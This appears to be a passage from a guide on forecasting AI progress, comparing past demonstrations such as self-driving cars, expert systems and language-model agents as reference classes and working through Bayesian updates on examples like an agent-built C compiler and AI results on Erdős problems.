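A forecaster should not expect other capabilities to become cheaper this quickly. With o3, spending 172 times as much raised the score by only about 12 percentage points, so a slightly better model could reach the higher score for a small fraction of the money. Prices can also differ more than 200-fold between models on sale at the same time. The Decoder reported that o4-mini matched o1-pro's 21% on ARC-AGI for about five cents a puzzle, compared with roughly $11 for o1-pro.

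By September 2026, OpenAI had turned to ARC-AGI-3, a successor made of small interactive games. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that the model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness but only 62.7% with the standard one. A buyer therefore needs to know whether a price or score is based on a harness they can use for their own work.

The time needed for a demonstrated task can also fall quickly. Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. In November, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the new model had done it in 30 hours, almost nine times faster. The cost may not have fallen as much, because a company can shorten a run by using more agents at once.

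### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, which later mathematicians have used as an informal test of AI. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, started a website in 2023 to track them. In October 2025, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney entered a problem listed there as open into ChatGPT, which pointed him to a paper that already contained a solution. He and Mark Sellke, who worked at OpenAI, then looked for more cases like this.

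Sellke announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, restated this as solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems in a post quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. According to The Decoder, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician at UCLA, thought such models were then most useful for speeding up basic research tasks such as literature review.

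Another OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, had written that GPT-5 solved a problem "by realizing that it had actually been solved 20 years ago". In an explanation that Marcus quoted, Bubeck said the remark was tongue-in-cheek and that he was excited about navigating existing knowledge.

The same kind of mistake happened again at Christmas. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of university, were giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts. This error was more informative than October's because the model had produced a proof, whereas GPT-5 had found papers. If the model worked the proof out instead of recalling it,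 it showed the relevant ability even though the problem had already been solved.

On 4 January 2026, about eleven weeks after Weil's post, Barreto and Price had a solution to Problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others. Nobody could find an earlier solution, and a program called Aristotle confirmed the logic. They had used GPT-5.2 Pro, which anyone could pay for, and had learned to present the problems to it as easier than they were.

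For a while, literature searches still settled more problems than new proofs did. A Google DeepMind team that examined 700 open problems in January solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine. In May, another DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If that was the cost per attempt, and the average was $300, each solution cost about $12,000, since the agent solved about one problem in 39.

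Then the results became much more important. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Tim Gowers, a mathematician at Cambridge and the Collège de France, wrote that he would have recommended the proof to one of the field's top journals without hesitation, and that no earlier AI proof had come close. Other mathematicians soon improved the result and used related methods to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

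OpenAI announced ten more advances on 1 August, the Navier–Stokes result in September, and 706 results at once in October. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, according to Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof-checkers the next day.

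By Alpöge's account, relayed in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore stronger evidence about an expert working with Claude than about Claude working alone. The proof's length and rough state also make it hard to tell yet how many new ideas it contains.

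The proof of the most famous problem came only 13 months after the false claim about minor ones. A forecaster who took Weil's embarrassment as evidence that AI could not do original mathematics would have been badly wrong. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had predicted rapid progress on open problems. According to Todd, Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

The debunked claim was right about the direction of progress because finding old theorems is closely related to proving some new ones. Many of the early solutions combined existing theorems that nobody had put together. Watson, by contrast, could find answers in text, but most of a cancer doctor's work requires other abilities. The Erdős problems also varied widely in difficulty, so a slightly better model could nearly always solve a few more.

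### What has not kept pace

AutoGPT's early users hoped for an assistant that could do ordinary office work unattended, but that has been slower to arrive. XLANG Lab found that agents handled individual clicks and commands well but lost track of the overall task. They forgot requirements, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked, and did not check the result. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own errors.

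In July 2026, Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* argued from the 20.6% result that larger models and more computing power were a dead end for computer use. That conclusion looks premature, since Steel.dev's leaderboard later listed Claude Fable 5.1 as fully completing 41.7% of tasks on *OSWorld 2.0*, although Anthropic had modified the tasks and grading. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, less than half the median time for a skilled person.

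Steelman Labs' complaint that people often find it easier to do the work themselves is harder to dismiss. Sai, an agent from the company Simular, earned 73.0% of the available credit on *OSWorld 2.0* but fully completed only 28.25% of the tasks. An expense claim with the right receipts but the wrong total might earn most of the credit, but an employer would have to send it back. Sai cost $15.70 per attempted task, or about $56 per completed task, and someone would still have to check which tasks it had completed.

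Agents have not replaced whole jobs even in software, where they do best. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, judged the model far from able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers.

Household robots have been slower still. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried it, a person controlled it remotely, and the robot took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. Anthropic reported substantial progress on robotics evaluations in November 2026, but success on a test is weak evidence that a robot can tidy an unfamiliar kitchen.

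### Why these lags were shorter

Measured by when a system went on sale, these lags look tiny beside those in earlier decades:

| Demonstration | Result at the time | Later result | Ordinary paid use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and Codex, 2020–21 | 0% and 28.8% on HumanEval | 92%, June 2024 | June 2022 |
| AutoGPT, March 2023 | About 14% of GAIA's easiest tasks | About 75% of a public set, late 2025 | January 2025, for OpenAI's Operator |
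| Devin, March 2024 | 13.86% on SWE-bench | Over 80% for Claude on the Verified subset, November 2025 | December 2024 |
| Claude's computer use, October 2024 | 14.9% on OSWorld | 83.5% on a corrected version, mid-2026 | October 2024 |
| o3 on ARC-AGI, December 2024 | 87.5% at about $4,600 a puzzle | 90.5% at $11.64, December 2025 | April 2025, in a weaker version |
| GPT-5 on Erdős problems, October 2025 | No new solutions | 9 of 353 open problems for DeepMind's agent, May 2026 | GPT-5 already on sale |

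The comparison with self-driving cars is not quite fair, because customers could discard an agent's failures. Anthropic could therefore sell an agent that completed 15% of its tasks, while Waymo could not have sold rides in a car that completed 15% of its trips. If the delay is measured from a demonstration until people can leave the system unsupervised, computer use has still not reached that point, almost four years after AutoGPT.

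The success rates are better evidence that something has changed. Todd attributes recent progress to training with more data and computing power, reinforcement learning, more computing power at the time of use, and better harnesses. All four can help with many kinds of task. Claude learned to use a calculator and could then use other software, so Anthropic avoided much of the work that had stopped older systems from spreading.

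Growing computing power is only part of the explanation. Computers also became much faster between 1970 and 1990, but programs like SHRDLU gained little because the extra speed let them search only slightly further ahead. Language models have used extra computing power to get better results on a wide range of tasks, first during training and then, as o3 showed, while answering. Progress from this source could slow if companies run short of money, chips or electricity.

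Developers can also use one improved model for many jobs at once. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, with record results in mathematics and computer use, customers of Cognition's agent Devin could benefit without waiting for Cognition to develop its own model.

The six successes in the table come from a few companies using similar methods, and often from the same families of models, so they are not independent evidence. If progress in those models slowed, progress in coding, office work and mathematics would probably slow together.

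## Judge which past cases the new one resembles

A forecaster who compares a new agent with Google's self-driving car will expect about six years to pass before anyone can pay to use it, while one who compares it with GPT-3 will expect two. Each comparison implies a reference class, the set of past cases the forecaster treats as similar to the new one. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class. Choosing a class is difficult because there are few well-documented cases, and most of the quick successes came from a handful of companies.

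### Fifteen demonstrations and what followed

In the table below, "lasting paid use" means that people kept paying for a system that did the demonstrated kind of work, whichever company made it, or that a firm kept using one in-house. "Wide use" means hundreds of thousands of regular users or weekly rides. Histories seldom record when outsiders first repeated the older results.

| Demonstration | Task | Outside trial or repeat | Lasting paid use | Wide use |
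|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown–IBM, 1954 | Translate Russian sentences | Not known | More than 12 years | About 50 years |
| SHRDLU, about 1970 | Move simulated blocks on request | Not known | None | None |
| XCON, 1978 | Configure computer orders | Not known | 3 years, inside DEC | None outside DEC |
| MYCIN, 1979 | Choose antibiotics | Not known | None | None |
| Long motorway drives, 1995 | Steer across a country | Same year, by a second team | 25 years | 31 years |
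| Automated highway, 1997 | Follow magnets in a closed lane | Not known | None | None |
| DARPA desert race, 2005 | Cross a closed desert course | Same event, by four other teams | 15 years | 21 years |
| Watson, 2011 | Answer quiz questions | Not known | None in cancer care | None in cancer care |
| Google's car, 2014 | Drive around Palo Alto | Within 9 years, by Cruise | 6 years | 12 years |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Turn descriptions into web pages | At once | 2 years | 2 years |
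| AutoGPT, 2023 | Pursue a goal unattended | At once | 22 months | Not yet |
| Devin, 2024 | Complete software jobs | 9 months | 9 months | About 2 years |
| Claude's computer use, 2024 | Operate desktop programs | Same day | Same day | Not yet |
| o3 on ARC-AGI, 2024 | Solve grid puzzles | 4 months, weaker version | 4 months, weaker version | No obvious market |
| GPT-5 on Erdős problems, 2025 | Solve open mathematics problems | 11 weeks | Already on sale | Unclear |

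Seven of the fifteen cases reached lasting paid use within three years. Six of those are language-model systems, and the other is XCON. Only GPT-3 and Devin led to wide use that quickly, and the date for Devin is rough because it is based on the spread of coding agents in general, which Willison says "got really good" in November 2025.

Famous cases are a biased sample. People remember XCON because it saved so much money and Watson because it failed so publicly, but easily forget demonstrations that led to dull, moderately useful products. The recent cases are also biased because no language-model demonstration is old enough to have a 25-year lag, and the ones that led nowhere have had little time to become known as failures. The dates for the three driving demonstrations all come from one service, Waymo's, so they are closer to one case than to three.

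### Seven features and the record

The next table records whether each demonstration had features that forecasters often take as good signs. "Open to trial" means that people outside the project could run the system on their own tasks. "Rate measured" means that somebody counted successes on tasks fixed beforehand. Easy checking refers to the demonstrated task, and low-stakes failure refers to the job people hoped the system would do.

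| Demonstration | Open to trial | Rate measured | General method | Series of improving results | Easy to check | Cheap failure | Task was most of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown–IBM | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| SHRDLU | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| XCON | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MYCIN | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Motorway drives | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
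| Automated highway | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Desert race | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Watson | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Google's car | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-3 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| AutoGPT | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Devin | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computer use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
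| o3 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Paid use within 3 years, with the feature** | 4 of 4 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 9 | 1 of 2 |
| **Paid use within 3 years, without it** | 3 of 11 | 3 of 7 | 1 of 9 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 13 |

Anyone who fills in such a table already knows how each case turned out, so hindsight can bias their entries. Georgetown–IBM counts as low-stakes failure here because a garbled sentence in a technical article mostly wastes the reader's time. Someone who thought a mistranslated Soviet paper could mislead a weapons designer would enter "No", and low-stakes failure would then have a record of seven in eight instead of seven in nine. Forecasters can avoid this problem by recording a new demonstration's features on the day it appears.

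The counts are also weaker evidence than they look. None of the six cases with costly failures reached paid use within three years. If the seven successes were spread at random among the fifteen cases, that would happen about once in 180 times. But the six language-model successes share methods and often models. Counting them as one case leaves ten cases and two successes, which raises the chance to 13%. The table is therefore better for finding questions to ask than for proving which features matter.

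### Features that bear on growth in capability

The general-method column matches the language-model cases exactly, so nobody can tell from this table whether the method, the date, the ease of distributing software or the developers' wealth made the difference.

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, a program using massive search defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. General methods later prevailed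 in computer vision too.

Sutton thinks researchers keep making the same mistake because building in knowledge helps at first. The gains then level off, while search and learning keep improving as computing gets cheaper. Far more computing power becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project.

Claude's computer use supports this view because it extended to programs outside its training. Pomerleau's 1995 switch from a neural network to a program he wrote himself is a counterexample, at least for timing. DEC also used XCON's hand-written rules for years. Even a forecaster who had learned the right lesson from chess in 1997 would not have known that Go would take another two decades.

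A method that keeps improving with more computing power can still be narrow. Search kept improving chess programs, but Brooks (2017) pointed out that both Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo would fail after a small rule change that a good human player could adapt to. Forecasters should therefore ask whether more computing power improves the system on many tasks or only on the one demonstrated.

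A series of improving results should be better evidence of growth than a single success. Devin's score on SWE-bench belonged to such a series, and coding agents kept improving. But scores can also be nearly flat just before a jump. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that scores on ARC-AGI rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, which led many people to expect years of slow progress. Then o3 scored 75.7%, even in its cheaper mode.

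Systems can improve steadily while their scores stay flat if a test gives credit only for complete solutions. Suppose a problem has ten steps and the system must get all of them right. A system that gets 70% of steps right solves 3% of such problems. At 80% it solves 11%, at 90% it solves 35%, and at 95% it solves 60%. Forecasters can look for partial scores, which may show progress years before the overall score rises.

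A steep series can also stop growing. Brooks used to show research sponsors how much music storage $400 would buy in an iPod: 10 gigabytes in 2003, then 20, 40, 80 and, in 2007, 160. Ten more years of doubling would have given about 160,000 gigabytes. The largest iPod in 2017 held 128, because customers needed no more once their whole music collection fitted. A forecaster should know what is driving a series before extending it.

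The rate of improvement matters too. In 1987, according to Brooks, Dickmanns's van drove itself for 20 km on a motorway. By 1995, VaMP's longest stretch without an interruption was about 160 km (100 miles), or three doublings in eight years. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has put the average distance between human drivers' mistakes at 400,000 miles. At the same rate, reaching that distance would have taken twelve more doublings, until about 2027. Two points make a very weak trend, and the length of the available road may have limited the first drive. Still, a forecaster in 1995 who extended even this rough trend would have expected a wait of decades.

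In the table, progress tended to follow demonstrations whose results were easy to check, as we would expect from the use of reinforcement learning. The Erdős problems fit this pattern. SHRDLU does not, because anyone could see whether it had moved the right block, but the program had no way to learn from that. AutoGPT is the opposite exception, since general agents improved greatly even though much of their work is hard to check. Progress has been weaker, though, on the open-ended tasks that METR tested.

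A measured success rate does little to distinguish the quick successes from the other cases. Devin's rate was quite an accurate guide to what customers would get, but MYCIN's careful evaluation did not lead to its use on a hospital ward. A measured rate does provide a reliable starting point. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) applies a similar standard to robots, defining a solid demonstration as "one that works again and again".

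### Features that bear on deployment

Low-stakes failure predicts early paid use better than any other feature in the table except a general method, but it has little to do with whether a system will improve. Anthropic could sell Claude's computer use while most attempts still failed because the failures did little harm. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, Narayanan argued that research assistants had proved more useful than shopping agents because their errors do less harm. A poor research report wastes some time, while a shopping agent can spend money on the wrong thing.

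Medicine is a common example of a field where failure can do serious harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), systems that match people's diagnostic accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and training for doctors. Low stakes don't help if a system has no practical use, as with SHRDLU, which was safe to try but did no work that anyone needed.

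Whether a demonstration covers most of the job, as XCON's did, is a better guide to when people can let a system work alone than to when a company can sell it. Six of the thirteen demonstrations that covered only part of a job led to paid use within three years. All six were language-model systems whose customers could do the rest of the work themselves. Google's car covered a whole trip in 2014 but took six years to reach paying passengers, because no driver would be there to help.

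All four systems that outsiders could try led to early paid use, but this evidence is partly circular, because Claude's computer use went on sale the day it appeared and GPT-5 was already on sale. Access mostly helps people judge what a system can do now. Andrej Karpathy told Patel that a demonstration you can interact with is "a bit better" than one somebody prepared to show you, but still falls well short of a product. AutoGPT's users discovered that shortfall within weeks. Closed demonstrations can also lead to products quickly, as Devin's did.

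The table has no column for falling cost because computing became cheaper throughout the period, so every entry would be "Yes". The falling price mattered a great deal for o3 because, within a year, customers could afford to reach a score that had been far too expensive. Cheaper computing was not enough for the 1995 drives because it left most of the reliability problem unsolved.

Cotra asked Narayanan about a hypothetical agent, built by a small team, that could reliably shop or plan a wedding but checked everything so many times that it was too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan said this would be "super convincing", because he did not expect cost barriers to last. But he had seen nothing to suggest that developers could get such reliability just by using more computing power. If he is right about costs, an expensive system that nearly always works is better evidence of future use than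 a cheap one that often fails.

### The case for treating long lags as normal

People who use self-driving cars and expert systems as the reference class think that most of the work remains after a demonstration, and that new methods don't change this. Brooks argues that people overestimate demonstrations partly because they confuse performance with competence. They see a machine do a task and wrongly assume it has the other abilities of a person who can do that task. If a person tells you that a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park, you can assume they know roughly how far a frisbee flies and that nobody eats one. An image-labelling program in 2017 could produce the same caption without being able to answer questions about either.

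Brooks also thinks technologists underestimate how long workplaces take to change. Factories still run on controllers that imitate the electrical relays of the 1960s, and he has seen factory computers running a version of Windows from 1990. One large manufacturer of industrial controllers told him it aimed for three software upgrades every 20 years. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he argues that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change move at different speeds, and that people often assume the speeds are the same.

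Brooks's record gives this view some weight. In January 2018, when many companies expected driverless cars within two years, he predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In mid-2026 he declared the prediction safe, expecting Waymo to grow from five major cities to ten that year. But Compton reported that Waymo was in 14 cities by 2 September. Waymo will be in about 32 cities by the end of 2027 if it keeps adding the same number each month, but more than 50 if it keeps growing by the same percentage. Brooks will probably be right, though by a smaller margin than he expected.

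Narayanan argues that better models might not remove the delay, because many important failures will appear only when agents do real tasks in real organisations, and collecting and learning from those failures takes time. Customers may also be reluctant to be test subjects.

Karpathy expects general software work to be harder than driving in some ways, because driving is only one of thousands of things people do. Patel added that a coding agent with a human driver's error rate would make its first serious mistake much sooner than the driver would, since it would be writing code all the time.

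### The case for a separate class

The other side thinks Brooks described the old systems correctly but that his description no longer applies. In 2017 he wrote that machine learning needed special code, special training data and a custom design for each new problem. A language model needs much less of this. Because one improved model serves many jobs, a demonstration in one field is evidence about the others.

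Patel applied this argument to driving. Engineers spent much of the self-driving decade teaching cars to recognise objects and respond sensibly to unfamiliar situations. Current models can already do much of this, so using them in a new field might be like moving a finished self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but does not take ten years. Karpathy partly agreed. He thought a special-purpose system might be harder to build because it does not benefit from general progress, but he doubted that developers were getting "magical generalization" automatically.

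Software can also spread quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and suggests that capable systems might speed up their own deployment. Brooks's 2018 forecasts allowed less time between demonstration and deployment for software than for machines. He put the earliest laboratory demonstration of a good conversational agent in 2023 and its deployment two years later, in 2025. For a robot that could get around almost any American home, he put an expensive product four years after the demonstration and an affordable one nine years after it.

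People who hold this view also think sceptics keep mistaking rapid growth for a plateau. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) calls this "exponential blindness". Its example is a University of Pennsylvania preprint arguing that METR's time-horizon curve was about to flatten. The same day, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that continued the trend. One day's releases could not rule out a later plateau, but METR's November results are much stronger evidence against an imminent one.

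Cotra and Narayanan agreed that the two views could be tested by how well training on tasks with plentiful data, such as games and code, carries over to messy real-world work. Narayanan said that substantial transfer would count against his view. The evidence since then is mixed, because Claude's computer skills carried over to new programs but later agents still lost track of long office tasks.

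The two sides often predict different outcomes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* separates a capability's first existence from its practical use and its effects on society, and notes that AI researchers usually forecast the first. On the present record, language-model agents deserve their own class for forecasts of capability growth on tasks that a computer can check, and of paid use under supervision. Driving and medicine are still better comparisons for unsupervised work where mistakes have serious consequences, because no language-model agent has a long record of such work yet.

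### Average over the classes

A forecaster who is unsure which class fits can give each a weight. Suppose that 20% of cases in the older class reached paid use within three years, compared with 70% in the language-model class. With 70% weight on the older class and 30% on the newer one, the base rate is:

0.70 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.14 + 0.21 = 0.35

These figures are illustrative, but similar numbers might be estimated from the table. Only one of the nine older cases reached paid use within three years, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (1 + 1) / (9 + 2), or 18%. All six newer cases did, but they are so closely related that they may count as only one or two independent cases. The rule then gives 67% or 75%, rather than the 88% for six independent cases.

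Every ten percentage points of weight that a forecaster moves to the newer class raises the base rate by five points. Two forecasters who agree on every fact in both tables could therefore get base rates of 25% and 65%, if one gives the newer class 10% weight and the other gives it 90%.

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, objected to forecasts of this kind. He thought people often used the good reputation of reference classes to justify much looser reasoning. A proper reference class has many cases that closely resemble the new one, while an analogy may have only a few that resemble it weakly. He also denied that forecasting research supports combining several methods with weights chosen by intuition. By his standard, fifteen famous demonstrations are a set of analogies, which is a good reason to distrust the second digit of 35%. But a forecaster who picks a single class also chooses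 weights by intuition, giving that class 100% and every other class 0%.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, shows how to update the weights on evidence. He combined several models of research progress to estimate when AI would match people at virtually any cognitive task. He set the initial weights by intuition, then reduced them most for the models that had most strongly predicted success by 2020. His central estimate of the probability by 2036 was 8%, and other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18%.

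The same method works for the two classes here. Suppose that a comparable new agent does reach paid use within three years. The older class gave this a 20% chance and the newer class 70%, so the forecaster multiplies the weights by those chances:

older class: 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14
newer class: 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21

Dividing each by their total of 0.35 gives new weights of 40% and 60%, and the base rate for the next case becomes 50%. If the agent had not reached paid use in time, the weight on the newer class would have fallen to about 14% and the base rate to about 27%. A single closely related success should move the weights less, because it partly repeats what the forecaster already knew.

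Forecasters should average the probabilities for a stated date, not the lags. If one class implies a lag of two years and the other 25, a weighted average of 18 years is unlikely under either class. Averaging probabilities keeps both possibilities in the forecast, with a substantial chance of early use and a long tail.

The weights should also depend on the outcome being forecast. If people will review the agent's work, failures do little harm and most of the weight belongs on the newer class. The older class needs more weight when the agent works unsupervised and its mistakes could do serious harm. A forecaster who has already shifted the weights because failures do little harm should not raise the probability again for the same reason.

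## Calculate the change to the forecast

Once forecasters have a starting probability, they can work out how far a particular demonstration should move it. The C compiler that a team of Claude agents wrote in February 2026 is a good case to practise on. Its maker published the cost, the method, the earlier failures and the remaining faults. A well-known forecaster also shortened his AI timeline (a probability distribution over when AI will reach stated milestones) partly because of the compiler.

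### Sixteen agents write a compiler

A compiler turns code that people can read into instructions that a chip can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how he had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the language C. Working without internet access, they produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system for three families of chip. It also compiled several widely used databases and the game Doom, and passed about 99% of the tests in most standard suites.

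Each agent ran in a loop, and no agent directed the others. An agent marked a job as taken by saving a small text file, did the work, and merged its changes into the shared code. The loop then started a new session, whose only record of earlier sessions was the notes and code they had left.

Carlini put most of his own effort into the harness. He found good test suites, wrote programs to check the agents' work, watched for mistakes and added tests to catch them. Near the end, the agents kept breaking old features when they added new ones, so he built a system to block changes that did this. When the agents tried to compile Linux, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the Linux files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the result failed, the bug was in the files Claude's compiler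 had handled, so each agent could look for a different bug in different files.

The compiler still had serious faults. It used GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC chips, because its own code for that stage was nearly twice the permitted size. Two of its other components were buggy, and Carlini used GCC's versions in the demonstration video. Its programs ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with every optimisation switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults and mostly failed, which led him to think the project had nearly reached the limits of the model.

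### What the compiler is worth by itself

Carlini had given the same project to earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. These failures make the success more informative because they show the task was hard enough to distinguish each model from the next. Carlini wrote that he had not expected such a result so early in 2026.

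How much the compiler should move a forecast depends on the claim. The first claim to consider is that agents can usually finish large software jobs that come with thorough tests. Compilers suit agents unusually well, since good tests already exist and GCC can supply the right answer. Anthropic might therefore have had a success like this to show even if agents failed at most other large jobs. A forecaster might put the chance of seeing such a success at 80% if the claim is true and 25% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 3.2, which raises a prior of 30% to 58%.

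A second claim is that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028. Researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean, and the compiler project tested neither skill. The chance of seeing the project's result might be 60% if the claim is true and 40% if it is false. That ratio of 1.5 raises a prior of 15% to 21%.

Two people who disagree about these results should compare their denominators, the 25% and the 40%. Almost everyone would expect a demonstration like this if rapid automation is coming, but people differ over how likely one would be if it isn't.

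### Greenblatt's revision

In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, published a larger revision. He had nearly doubled his probability that AI research and development would be fully automated by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a bit below 30%. The compiler is only one of the reasons he gives in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering).

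Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had beaten his expectations, but he did not think this meant much by itself, because some models are bound to be large jumps. Then Opus 4.6 beat his expectations too. He also expected companies to use much more computing power for training in 2026, and thought better harnesses could get more out of existing models. He had expected progress to be slower in 2026 than in 2025, and now expected it to be faster.

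Greenblatt had also run his own trials. He gave agents two software jobs that he thought would take a person 3 to 30 years. After he spent an hour or two writing instructions, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, although the code was poor. On a hard AI research problem, they made progress worth a few days to a little over a week of work. They came up with few good ideas there and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

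He thought the difference arose because an agent can write its own tests for an easy-to-verify task and keep correcting its mistakes until the budget runs out. He had expected the 50% time horizon on such tasks to be about four times longer than on METR's set, but now thought it was about 20 times longer.

Some of what Greenblatt saw supported later dates. Agents still had bad judgement in many fields, and their judgement was improving much more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. He called his numbers unstable and said he had moved his forecast somewhat back towards later dates in the week before he published.

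One critic replied that tasks like the compiler look longer than they are because they divide so easily. By this argument, a task's length should be measured by the hours each person would need if a company could keep replacing its workers with newcomers. A newcomer to the compiler project could pick one failing test, look up the correct behaviour in GCC, fix the fault and leave. Carlini's figures support this. Each session started fresh, and if 16 agents ran day and night for two weeks, they worked about 5,400 hours in all, an average of less than three hours per session.

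Greenblatt largely accepted the point and thought that the horizon measured this way might be only a few days. But he argued that even a week-long horizon could speed up AI research a great deal. That depends on how much of the research can be split into pieces that someone can check cheaply. By his own account, not much can at present, because most experiments are expensive or need judgement to design and interpret. The critic's argument therefore weakens the compiler more as evidence about automated research than as evidence about software.

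### The implied likelihood ratio

Greenblatt's two probabilities imply a likelihood ratio, although he did not publish one. His odds rose from 0.15 / 0.85, or 0.176, to 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.429. Dividing the new odds by the old gives about 2.4. He revised as if everything he had learned was about 2.4 times as likely in a world where full automation arrives by the end of 2028 as in one where it doesn't.

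But according to a footnote in his post, the 30% is for a slightly weaker milestone, the point at which a company would do better to dismiss everyone working on AI research than to go back to the AI of 2020. For full automation, where dismissing them would slow the work by only about 5%, he gives "perhaps 26%". The 26% figure implies a ratio of 2.0.

The table applies these ratios, and the more cautious 1.5, to three starting points:

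| Prior | Ratio of 1.5 | Ratio of 2.0 | Ratio of 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 10% | 11% |
| 15% | 21% | 26% | 30% |
| 50% | 60% | 67% | 71% |

A forecaster who starts at 5% and accepts the ratio of 2.4 moves up by six percentage points, while one who starts at 50% moves up by 21. The gap between them grows from 45 points to 59, even though they agree on how strong the evidence is. A sceptic who ends at 11% may therefore have taken the demonstration fully into account.

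Ratios also let us separate the effect of one event from the rest of a revision. If the compiler alone justifies a ratio of 1.5, dividing the total ratio of 2.4 by 1.5 gives a combined ratio of 1.6 for everything else Greenblatt learned, given the compiler.

### Count a shared cause once

We can multiply the ratios for several demonstrations only if the demonstrations are independent once we know whether the claim is true. Greenblatt mentions at least five kinds of demonstration, including the compiler, cyber results and his own trials, but these came within a few months of one another and relied largely on the same generation of models. Assigning each a ratio of 1.5 and multiplying them gives 7.6, which would raise the forecast from 15% to 57% and probably overstate the evidence.

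For two demonstrations, the correct rule is:

combined ratio = ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given the first

The second factor is often close to 1. Suppose all five demonstrations depend on whether the latest model is unusually strong. A forecaster thinks a strong model was 60% likely if automation is coming by 2028 and 40% likely if it isn't. Each demonstration has a 90% chance of appearing if the model is strong and a 10% chance if it isn't.

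The chance of seeing one particular demonstration is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%, if automation is coming. It is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 42%, if it is not. The ratio of these chances is 1.38. Multiplying the ratios for five such demonstrations would give 5.0 and raise a forecast from 15% to 47%.

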